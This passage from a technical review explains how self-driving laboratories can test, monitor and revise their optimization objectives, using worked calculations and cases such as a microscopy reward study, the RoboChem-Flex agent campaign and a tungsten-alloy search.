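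Objectives that reward learning avoid some of the problems of a performance score, but they have their own. A sampler that chooses the least predictable result can get stuck in a noisy region, because more measurements there never make the next reading predictable. Suppose the surrogate's uncertainty about the true response is 1 unit in region A and 3 in region B, and the measurement noise is 10 units in A and 1 in B. The total spread is √(1 + 100) = 10.0 in A and √(9 + 1) = 3.2 in B, so the sampler keeps measuring A. The expected information gain is

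½ log₂(1 + model variance / noise variance),

which is 0.007 bits in A and 1.66 bits in B. Information gain therefore avoids the trap, provided that the software has a good estimate of the noise in each region. Dual-GP tackled a similar problem by excluding the noisy region altogether.

Noise also inflates the scientific value function, because two spectra of the same sample are never identical. With 500 channels and 10 counts of noise in each, they are typically 316 counts apart. Without noise, the complete loss of a peak 100 counts high and 20 channels wide would produce a distance of only about 388 counts. Carbone and colleagues warn that their function can overvalue noisy regions, especially if the noise varies across the search space, and recommend a distance measure that noise affects less.

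Novelty scores, which reward results unlike any earlier ones, are even easier to inflate by mistake. A bubble in the light path or a loose cable can produce a different strange spectrum every time and so keep earning a high score. Blank samples can look novel too. Carbone and colleagues point out that, in Brookhaven's data from 375 nanoparticle syntheses, anomaly detection could flag a region simply because its samples absorbed no light. Their own function gave that region its lowest value because the neighbouring spectra were equally blank. Repeating the measurement would reveal the bubble or loose cable, but it would not rule out the blank samples.

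A wrong model is harder to guard against, because the software uses the model's own probabilities to calculate information gain. Suppose a misaligned detector makes the phase readings at 50% B no better than coin tosses, but the model still treats them as 90% accurate. The calculated gain from the first reading is still 0.531 bits. If three readings agree, which will happen 25% of the time, the software will assign one hypothesis a probability of 99.9%, even though the readings contain no information about which hypothesis is true.

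### Reward, uncertainty and error under a microscope

Kalinin's electron-microscopy study measured how much apparent learning can differ from real learning. A controller divided a fixed amount of time between imaging and measuring spectra, and a model learned to predict the spectral intensity at each location from the image around it. The study replayed real data from one specimen, so Kalinin could compare the predictions with 300 measured responses that the controller never received.

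The controller couldn't use that prediction error as its reward, because a live experiment wouldn't have it. It instead received

reward = N / (N + N₀) · (U_before − U_after),

where U is the model's average uncertainty over 32 fixed images and N is the number of spectra so far. The first factor gives less weight to early changes, when the model has little data. N₀ is the number of spectra at which the model has made half of its expected improvement.

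With this weighting, the total reward can differ from the net reduction in uncertainty. With N₀ = 30, suppose U rises by 0.2 when N is 30 and falls by 0.2 when N is 90. The rewards are −0.10 and +0.15, which add up to 0.05 even though U has returned to its starting value.

Lower uncertainty didn't reliably mean better predictions either. Kalinin tested a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a convolutional neural network, and deep kernel learning (which fits a Gaussian process to features that a neural network extracts). The table shows the campaigns that rewarded falling uncertainty.

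| Model | Correlation between falling uncertainty and falling error | Steps with lower uncertainty that increased the error | Final prediction error | Campaigns that found the strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.01 | 50% | 34.0 | 0 of 12 |
| Convolutional network | −0.53 | 70% | 36.6 | 3 of 12 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.04 | 48% | 38.0 | 8 of 12 |

For two of the models, a step that made the model more confident was about as likely to worsen its predictions as to improve them. The convolutional network's predictions usually got worse as its confidence grew. At the end, only 46% of the measured values fell within 1.96 standard deviations of its predictions, compared with the 95% expected if the errors are normal and the uncertainty is accurate.

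The models rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. The random forest made the best predictions across the specimen but never found the strongest response, while deep kernel learning found it most often but had the largest error. The total rewards don't show which model did better, because each model calculates uncertainty differently.

For all three models, a fixed schedule that alternated images and spectra ended with a lower prediction error than the trained controller. The test images had the same size and sharpness as the schedule's images, which probably helped it. Kalinin also cautions that weak correlations between single steps don't rule out a benefit over a whole campaign. But the results are a good reason to judge a learning campaign by its predictions on data kept out of the search, even though collecting that data uses some of the budget.

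### Mixing the aims and choosing when to switch

One way to pursue both aims is to add them:

score = expected improvement + k · information gain.

If improvement is measured in percentage points of yield, k is the number of points the designer would give up for one bit of information. Suppose one candidate offers 3 points and 0.1 bits, and another offers 0.5 points and 0.9 bits. The second scores higher if k is above about 3.1. Expected improvement also shrinks as the search approaches the optimum, so with a fixed k the software may return to mapping late in the campaign, when few experiments remain that could use the new knowledge. Reducing k as the budget runs down prevents this, but isn't necessary if the map is itself one of the results the scientists want.

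CAMEO's alternative was to switch from mapping to optimizing at a preset point. The best point depends on how much more mapping would help. Suppose a search in the right phase region would end with a score of 90, and one in the wrong region with 70. If each mapping experiment takes a run away from the later search and so lowers the final score by 0.3 points, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of choosing the right region by more than 0.3 / 20, or 1.5 percentage points. Mapping is therefore worth continuing if the next experiment would raise that chance from 70 to 75%, but not from 95 to 96%.

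A convergence threshold like CAMEO's 80% is easier to apply because it doesn't require estimating those scores. But a map can converge and still be wrong. If a phase occupies only 4 of 177 compositions, 15 randomly chosen measurements have a 70% chance of missing it, and the map could converge without it. After reaching its threshold, CAMEO searched only the region with the highest predicted value. Kusne and colleagues note that an additional exploration rule could stop the search from fixating on one region. Reserving a small, fixed number of later experiments for the other regions would do this.

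## Testing an objective before it runs a campaign

A laboratory can find many of the faults described so far before a campaign starts, mostly using samples it has already made. But these tests assume that the instrument's reading tracks the property of interest, and making sure it does can take most of the effort.

### Getting a reading worth scoring

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built a self-driving laboratory for air-sensitive chemistry at Argonne National Laboratory. They were looking for solvents for flow batteries, which store energy in dissolved molecules. The charged form of these molecules slowly decays, and contact with air speeds the decay. The team therefore had to measure its half-life in many solvents, over days or weeks, without letting air in, and they tried four methods.

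| Method | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance | Detects the charged molecule directly | One sample at a time; 15 combinations took about 3,110 hours |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | A robot loads up to 120 tubes | Overlapping, shifting peaks that software struggled to interpret |
| Gas chromatography | Separates and measures the decay products | Air entered through punctured seals; 15 minutes per sample |
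| Light absorption in a plate reader | Up to 384 samples per plate | Shows little beyond how fast the colour fades |

The team chose the plate reader. On the first plates, control samples bleached from the top down because air was getting through the sealing film, so they put a reader in a nitrogen-filled glovebox. Some solvents also attacked the plastic plates, and one turned its well black almost immediately. Then dew formed on the seals and shifted the spectra.

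An optimizer using data from those early plates would have treated leaks, dissolving plastic and dew as properties of the solvents. A cloudy well might even have counted as a stable solution, because lasting colour was the sign of stability.

After the team dealt with these problems, two readers could handle 768 samples a week. Predictive models then made the search only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial. The team attribute this limited gain to the chemistry, because changing a single atom can dramatically alter a molecule's properties.

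### Ranking ten past results blind

Once the reading is sound, the designer picks about ten past samples, including some poor and some odd ones. Two or three experts rank them from the raw data, without seeing the scores or the recipes. Spearman's rank correlation then compares their order with the score's:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a sample's two ranks and n is the number of samples. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are two invented scores for the same ten samples.

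| Experts' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by score X | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by score Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

For each score, the squared differences add up to 42, so ρ = 1 − 252/990 = 0.75. But X puts the experts' seventh choice first, and an optimizer would then search around that sample. Y gets the top three right and undervalues one good sample, which is much less harmful. The designer should therefore look at the largest disagreements as well as the correlation, and ask the experts what they saw in those samples.

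Berridge's chromatographic function would have failed the test. Its ranking of the six simulated chromatograms that Rakić and colleagues scored has a rank correlation of −0.49 with the ranking the team wanted. Capping each resolution at 2 raises the correlation only to 0.20.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because ten samples in random order reach a correlation of 0.56 about one time in 20, and past samples can't show how the score behaves in regions nobody has tried. If the experts disagree strongly with each other, they may have different uses in mind, and no score will satisfy them all until they agree on the aim.

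### Changing what should not matter

Next, the designer alters the raw data to imitate changes that don't affect the material, then recalculates the scores. Doubling every count imitates a longer exposure, halving it imitates dilution, and adding a constant imitates a raised baseline. Diluting and remeasuring a real sample or two also helps, because multiplying the data doesn't reproduce noise or a saturated detector.

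If the software integrates the spectra of the green emitters from 400 to 900 nanometres, a background of 14 counts, less than 2% of recipe A's peak height, adds 7,000 to the area. If only A's spectrum has this background, A's area rises from 19,160 to 26,160 and exceeds B's 26,080.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, screened 24 reaction conditions for making an organic dye. They filtered the samples by hand, which diluted some more than others. To correct for dilution, they added the same amount of another compound, acetanilide, to every well before filtering, then divided the product's peak area by acetanilide's. If filtering lowers both concentrations by 20%, the ratio stays the same, while the product's raw peak area falls by 20%.

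The range of data chosen for a fit can also affect the score. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) worked with spectra of gallium oxide films from an earlier campaign. Each film's score was its Urbach energy, a measure of optical quality that should be low. A script calculated it by fitting a line to part of the film's spectrum. One film scored 183.0 millielectronvolts, but shifting the ends of the fitted range by up to about 0.02 electronvolts gave values from 172.6 to 192.7 millielectronvolts for the same film.

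This script sets the range separately for each film and widens it until the fit is good enough, so two films 5 millielectronvolts apart could easily change places. The ranking would stay the same if every film's score shifted by the same amount. A score is too sensitive if harmless changes move it by as much as the difference between the best samples. The robustness terms described earlier cover variation in the process itself, which is a separate test.

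### Running the cheapest route to a high score

The designer then asks how someone who cared only about the score would raise it with the least effort. Likely answers are the shortest reaction time, the lowest catalyst loading, the most concentrated sample or a blank. It helps to ask someone who didn't write the objective. The laboratory runs the suggested condition and checks its score.

In Liu and colleagues' screen, the mixtures containing sodium hypochlorite had high conversion because they used up nearly all the starting material, but even the best of them made only 7 to 8% as much product as the best well, which contained potassium permanganate. They point out that conversion alone would have selected poor conditions, so they scored the amount of product. They also included control wells, one with only solvent and another with starting material but no oxidant.

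If the suggested condition scores well, the designer can add a limit or change the figure of merit before the campaign begins. If it scores badly, there may still be another route to a high score that nobody thought of.

### Simulated campaigns

Some faults appear only when an optimizer uses the score repeatedly. Epps and colleagues looked for them with their simulator of a quantum-dot reactor, which models the dots as well as the failures described earlier. It uses three Gaussian processes to predict the emission energy, linewidth and quantum yield for each recipe, then adds random noise to each prediction.

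The team compared more than 150 strategies for choosing experiments, using over 600,000 simulated runs. Doing those runs on the real reactor would have taken 7.5 years and 400 litres of chemicals. They repeated campaigns 100 times because random sampling can beat even the best method in a single campaign.

To test the objective itself, the team tried seven sets of weights for the score, which was a weighted mean of emission energy, linewidth and yield. Most gave similar spectra. With 80% of the weight on energy and 10% on each of the other two, the search came closest to the target energy after 20 experiments, without sacrificing linewidth or yield. Raising the weight on energy to 98% made the energy less accurate, which ranking finished samples could not have revealed. The team think the search settled too early on the first promising region.

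A simulation can also show how noise or a penalty for failed runs changes the outcome, and roughly how many experiments the campaign will need. The designer should look at every predicted property of each simulated campaign's winner, not only its score. If 20 out of 100 simulated campaigns end with a dim dot of exactly the right colour, the designer should change the weights.

But the simulator can't reveal a flaw in the measurements it was built from. It predicts three numbers, so if some dots had a second emission band that none of them captured, no simulated campaign would show it. OPERA's simulations could expose false gains only because the team had included a physical reference and withheld it from the models. Epps and colleagues also warn that their simulator is probably smoother than the real process, which makes the search look better than it is.

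Replaying saved raw data tests more of the analysis, because the software has to process real files. Liu and colleagues did this after measuring their whole plate of 28 wells. A language-model agent chose wells, and a simulated instrument returned the saved file for each one. The agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed at least eight injections. In the one campaign that allowed 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only on the 21st injection. The larger budget had apparently changed how it searched. A replay can't return a result for a condition nobody has measured, though.

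Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend a pilot run on the real equipment before any long campaign. The pilot should cover different parts of the search space and check that the software correctly extracts the score, handles failures and saves the data.

### Checks during the run

The most useful safeguard is a second measurement that stays out of the score. In the dye campaign of Qin and colleagues, this could be the absorbance at 500 nanometres, where two mixtures that match at the three scored wavelengths may still differ. The reading remains an independent check only if the optimizer never receives it, since the optimizer would otherwise select for it. To save time, the laboratory can take the reading only for each new record score and, say, every tenth sample. The ordinary samples are needed because record scores are often so close together that noise hides any relationship between the score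 and the second measurement.

The analysis method, including its software, should stay fixed during a campaign so that early and late scores are comparable. In Liu and colleagues' screen, the instrument maker's program reported no product in wells where the agent's analysis found 5 or 6% of the best well's response. Switching to the instrument maker's program halfway through a campaign would have turned those weak results into zeros.

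The fixed method sometimes fails, and the gallium oxide script returned no value for 20 of 203 spectra. Wakabayashi and Ogawa let a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, adjust a few preset fitting parameters, with at most three attempts per spectrum and a record of every change. The model recovered 16 values and left the other four missing. Nine of the repairs only relaxed the required quality of fit. The model processed each spectrum in a separate session, so it couldn't adjust one film's value based on another's.

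This is a sensible way to limit repairs, but the model also accepted all 183 values the script returned. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that they didn't establish whether the model can recognize a wrong value when the analysis runs normally. A repaired value also comes from slightly different rules, so someone should check it before it counts as a record.

Locking the method requires control over who can edit the settings. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the researcher approved the metric, the instrument method and a limit of 20 injections in advance. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, and the limit was raised to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record. It didn't affect the scores, but someone could presumably have changed the metric the same way.

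Whenever a sample sets a record, a person should look at its raw data. This takes little time, because 50 results in random order contain only four or five records on average. A guided search will produce more, but still few compared with the number of experiments.

The laboratory should also repeat the winning recipe with fresh samples. If 50 recipes are equally good and the results have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest reading will be about 4.5 points too high on average. The laboratory should leave that reading out when it averages the repeats, because the search selected it for being high.

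Liu and colleagues ran each reaction only once, and their results with permanganate, their best oxidant, show why repeats matter. With 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents, the product responses were 30, 78, 27 and 100% of the best. A second analysis of the same data gave almost the same pattern, so peak integration didn't cause the dip at 2 equivalents. The dip could be real chemistry or a mistake in preparing one well, and finding out which would require running the reactions again.

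Finally, Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest running a reference experiment at intervals. If the same recipe gives a different score in the third week, the equipment or the ingredients have probably changed.

### When to stop

The designer should write down the conditions for pausing before the first run, when there is no promising result to protect. The main trigger is a score that keeps rising while the withheld measurement gets worse. A workable rule is to pause after three new records in a row if the withheld measurement has worsened each time. If the score and the withheld measurement were unrelated, this would happen by chance about 1 time in 24.

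Two other events justify a pause. The first is a reference experiment giving a result more than three standard deviations from the average of its earlier runs. The second is two record results in a row failing to beat the previous best when the laboratory repeats them, because the search is then probably following noise.

A campaign can also end while its objective is still working. Robertson and colleagues were still finding promising solvents when they stopped, but so rarely that they decided further successes weren't worth the effort. They had to buy more than half of the roughly 150 chemicals, often from small suppliers, and prepare them all by hand.

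## Changing the objective during a campaign

When a campaign pauses, someone often proposes changing the objective. The right response depends on what prompted the proposal.

| Situation | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The score was wrong | The scientists would reject the top sample by the standards they had on the first day | Correct the score, recalculate every result and withdraw claims that relied on the old one |
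| The target is out of reach | Results level off short of the target, and repeats confirm it | Change the ingredients or equipment, or accept a lower target and report the miss |
| The scientists want something else | The top sample still meets the original aim | Close the old campaign with its results intact and start a new one from the same data |

Möller and colleagues encountered the first situation in a computational search for phosphine ligands, molecules that tune a metal catalyst. The hypervolume of the results rose by 31%, but their agent detected that the search was mostly finding smaller ligands with similar electronic properties. It rated the objective for the ligands' bulk as uninformative and recommended stopping.

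A score with wrong values can still guide a search if it ranks the candidates well. In another of the team's campaigns, the agent looked for light-emitting molecules in which a particular energy gap is negative. It used a calculation that took little compute and ranked the molecules well, but gave even the best one a gap of +0.223 electronvolts. The agent could still use the ranking, but a rule to stop at the first negative gap would never have ended the search.

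It is easy to declare a target unreachable too early. In the dye campaign described earlier, Bayesian optimization never matched the third colour, but a language model matched it with its 11th mixture. The agent in the contact-angle campaign gave up on 65 degrees after a single reading of 67.8. Its earlier repeats had a standard deviation of about 1.2 degrees. If that scatter is typical, a mixture with a true angle of 66 degrees, which would have counted as a success, would read 67.8 or more about 7% of the time.

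Seeing some data can be enough to change what scientists want from an experiment, so Biswas and colleagues let microscopists vote on their target during a campaign.

### From a green score to yield alone

The RoboChem-Flex campaign, whose failed readings came up earlier, is a well-documented case of changed wishes. The robot used light to attach a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. Yield was the main objective. The second was the agent's own green score, which it calculated as

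green score = 100 × (1 − (c + a + n + l) / 4).

Here c, a and n are the amounts of catalyst, trifluoroacetic anhydride and pyridine N-oxide, each rescaled to run from 0 at its lowest allowed value to 1 at its highest. The light term, l, is the lamp intensity as a fraction multiplied by the rescaled reaction time. The agent then combined the two objectives:

combined score = (yield / 100)^0.8 × (green score / 100)^0.2.

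This is the weighted geometric mean introduced with desirability functions.

After 16 valid results, the operator asked what the optimizer was maximizing, and the agent explained the formula. After 20 valid runs, the best yield was 48.5%, from run 17, with a green score of 82.5. On 26 July 2026, the operator asked for a new campaign that would maximize yield alone and start from all 20 results. The operator did not give a reason for the change in the request.

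The agent left the old campaign paused and created a separate one with the same data. It could still record the green score, but the optimizer no longer used it. The first new recipe, run 21, used 51% more catalyst and 24% more anhydride than run 17. The yield rose to 58.8% and the green score fell to 74.4.

### Rescoring the runs by hand

The agent suggested that the green score had kept the doses too low. We can check how strongly the score favored low doses by scoring run 21 with the original formula. Run 21 used 0.00189 equivalents of catalyst (moles per mole of starting material), 1.997 of anhydride and 1.392 of N-oxide, with the lamp at 50% for 14.17 minutes.

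- c = (0.00189 − 0.001) / 0.003 = 0.297
- a = (1.997 − 0.9) / 2.6 = 0.422
- n = (1.392 − 0.9) / 2.1 = 0.234
- l = 0.5 × (14.17 − 2) / 88 = 0.069

These add up to 1.022, which gives a green score of 74.4. The combined score is 0.588^0.8 × 0.744^0.2 = 0.616. The table shows the same calculation for five earlier runs.

| Run | Yield (%) | Green score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 0.121 |
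| 7 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 98.3 | 0.381 |
| 19 | 45.1 | 85.5 | 0.512 |
| 17 | 48.5 | 82.5 | 0.539 |
| 21 | 58.8 | 74.4 | 0.616 |

Run 21 would have been a record under the old objective too. Given its green score, a yield of only 49.8% would have been enough to beat run 17 on the combined score. The new objective also barely changed the ranking of the first 20 runs. The top 11 are in the same order under both objectives, and run 3 moves the most, from 12th by yield to 17th by the combined score.

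So the green score had only a mild influence, and we can't credit the whole gain to removing it. The old campaign might have found a similar recipe with a few more runs, and one experiment after the change isn't enough to tell.

The change of objective also hid a flaw in the green score, which depends only on the settings and so ignores how much product a run makes. Möller and colleagues later calculated reaction mass efficiency, the mass of product as a percentage of the mass of starting material, catalyst and reagents, excluding solvent. It rose from 18.0% for run 17 to 19.6% for run 21, which made more product, although the green score fell. Run 7 had a perfect green score but a mass efficiency of only about 8%. If the operator wanted to save material per gram of product, the original score was already wrong before the objective changed.

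### The human-directed campaign

The table compares the agent's campaign with the human-directed one mentioned earlier, which used the same reaction and robot.

| | Human-directed | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the published record | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Anhydride in the best recipe | 3.5 equivalents | 2.0 equivalents |
| Mass efficiency of the best recipe | 15.3% | 19.6% |
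| Total cost, excluding labour | €233 | €203 |

About half of the agent's cost was the language model. After 18 runs, the human-directed campaign had spent as much on chemicals as the agent had cost in total, and it had already reached 63.9%. But that result came from its starting design, and its optimizer didn't improve on it until run 29. The two campaigns also differed in their search spaces, starting experiments and lengths. Möller and colleagues therefore don't claim that either searched more effectively, and they are right not to, since there was only one campaign of each kind.

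The comparison does give a rough account of resources, but even that depends on which runs are counted. After run 21, the agent's campaign produced two failures, yields of 54.5% and 45.8%, and three zeros. A technician advised discarding all seven runs, and the campaign restarted with refilled stock solutions. The published comparison lists two zero-yield runs for the agent's campaign and 27 for the human-directed one, but including the discarded runs would raise the agent's count to five. The figures for materials cover 23 runs, whereas the robot's run numbers show 37 requests, including failures, from the first starting experiment to the end of the campaign.

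The human-directed recipe beats run 21 even on the agent's original score. It used a two-minute reaction, so the light term is zero, and its combined score is roughly 0.64 to 0.68, depending on the exact catalyst loading. Run 21 scored 0.616.

The agent, however, had told the operator that two minutes was too short. It based this on four two-minute runs, which used at most 1.4 equivalents of anhydride and yielded 12 to 16%. The human-directed recipe used 3.5 equivalents, with the lamp at full power and a different salt of the same ruthenium catalyst. The green score had rewarded short reactions with little reagent, so the data contained almost no evidence about short reactions with a lot of reagent.

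### How to make the change

These cases suggest a procedure.

1. Pause the loop and save the raw data, the separate measurements and the record of failed runs.
2. Write down the new rule, the date, the reason and who approved it, before calculating any new scores.
3. Rescore every earlier run. If the method of extracting a number has changed, go back to the raw data.
4. Refit the surrogate and reset the best score so far.
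5. Reserve a few runs for conditions that the old objective discouraged.
6. Start a new record. Compare runs from before and after the change only when the same rule has scored both.

Rescoring past experiments takes little work if the new objective uses only quantities the laboratory has already measured. If it adds an unmeasured quantity, such as purity, somebody has to measure stored samples or leave its values for earlier experiments missing.

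If the software models each measurement separately and only the way of combining them has changed, the surrogates can stay the same, but the software must recalculate the best score under the new objective. Suppose a candidate has a predicted yield of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the best yield so far is run 17's 48.5%, the candidate's expected improvement is 2.8 points. If the software kept the old combined record of 0.539 and read it as a yield of 53.9%, expected improvement would drop to 0.6 points, and the search would undervalue a good candidate.

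The same mistake is easy to make in a chart. A curve that joined run 17's old score of 0.539 to run 21's yield of 0.588 would show a gain of 9%, but the gain was 21% by yield alone and 14% by the old score.

### An alloy search that changed with every batch

In *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe a campaign some of them had worked on to develop tungsten-based alloys for use above 2,000 °C. They had planned it as a well-defined optimization problem, but the requirements changed in every batch.

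| Batch | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minimum tungsten content, a single crystal structure from 2,000 °C up to the start of melting, a strength above 50 MPa at 2,000 °C, and a narrow solidification range to limit cracking |
| 2 | A higher temperature for the start of melting, and new ductility criteria |
| 3 | Finer composition steps, another ductility criterion, and a strength floor lowered to 40 MPa |
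| 4 | A composite score for strength, ductility and solidification in place of simple filters |
| 5 | Rhenium allowed, more measures of printability, and a strength model updated with new data |

The team added ductility criteria for the second batch because the early requirements had proved inadequate. A strong alloy that cracks is useless, so this change corrected an omission in the score. Lowering the minimum strength in the third batch was a trade-off, which the team made to favour ductility. The campaign produced several candidate alloys, but a chart of its best score over all five batches would have meant very little because the scoring criteria had changed.

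Khatamsaz and colleagues propose letting software search for the right problem as well as the right alloy. Each candidate problem is a set of weights on the properties of interest, and the search works as follows:

1. The software picks a set of weights and finds the alloy that best solves that problem.
2. A person compares this alloy with earlier ones, and the votes give the weights a utility.
3. A Gaussian process predicts the utility of untried weights. It treats two sets as similar if the absolute differences between their weights add up to a small number. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) are 0.2 apart.
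4. Expected improvement selects the next set of weights.

The person can change their mind without restarting the search, because the problems already solved and their alloys remain available for new votes. Some sets of weights have no solution, so a classifier learns to filter them out.

The team tested this on simulated turbine-blade alloys of molybdenum, niobium, titanium, vanadium and tungsten. A fixed formula stood in for the person's votes:

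utility = 1.5 × ductility + 1.3 × strength + density + solidification range,

where each term is itself a utility with its own curve. They ran 30 searches of 40 rounds, each starting from 40 known alloys, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The best alloy had a strength of 207 MPa, just past the 200 MPa at which the strength term reaches 99% of its maximum. Its density was 7.8 grams per cubic centimetre, and going below 8 earned nothing more. The search had therefore stopped paying for improvements that the formula didn't value.

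But the preferences never changed during the test, so it didn't evaluate the feature most relevant here. The team compared the results with the highest possible utility, which doesn't show whether the method beats simply maximizing the same formula over the alloys. They also point out that in a real laboratory, people would vote directly on the alloys, without needing a precise problem formulation. The method would then be close to the preference learning described earlier, and the hard part would be getting reliable votes.

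### Choosing the goal after seeing the results

Revising an objective during a campaign lets scientists pick whichever goal they happened to reach. Suppose a campaign measures ten independent properties and improves none of them. If each has a 5% chance of showing a convincing gain by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Scientists who then adopt that property as the objective can mistakenly report a chance result as an improvement.

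Making the sample again and testing only the chosen property removes most of this risk. A lucky gain has a 5% chance of passing the new test, so the overall chance of a false success falls from 40% to 2%. In their review of embodied AI, Xu and colleagues similarly treat a campaign's findings as candidate claims until fresh, independent tests confirm them. The published record includes no such test of the 58.8% yield. The closest evidence is run 22, which used a similar recipe with somewhat more catalyst and anhydride and gave 52.3%.

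Keeping the measurements separate also makes it possible to check how much the winner depends on the choice of rule. In the RoboChem-Flex data, with exponents on yield and the green score that sum to 1, run 21 beats run 17 whenever the exponent on yield is above about 0.35. The operator's change of that exponent from 0.8 to 1 therefore didn't affect which recipe won. If the winner had changed at 0.9, the reason for the revision would have mattered much more.

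A log lets other people make these checks. Möller and colleagues published the operator's exchanges with the agent, so we know about the seven discarded runs. The technician's cut-off is more credible than deleting the zeros alone because it also removed good yields. However, it was set after the results were in. The log would be even more useful if the operator had recorded why yield alone became the goal.

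Confirmation runs can show that an alloy with a strength of 42 MPa meets a new floor of 40 MPa, but not whether 40 MPa is enough. The designer should ask someone who knows the application and hasn't seen the results. If that person says the part needs 50 MPa, the campaign has missed its target.
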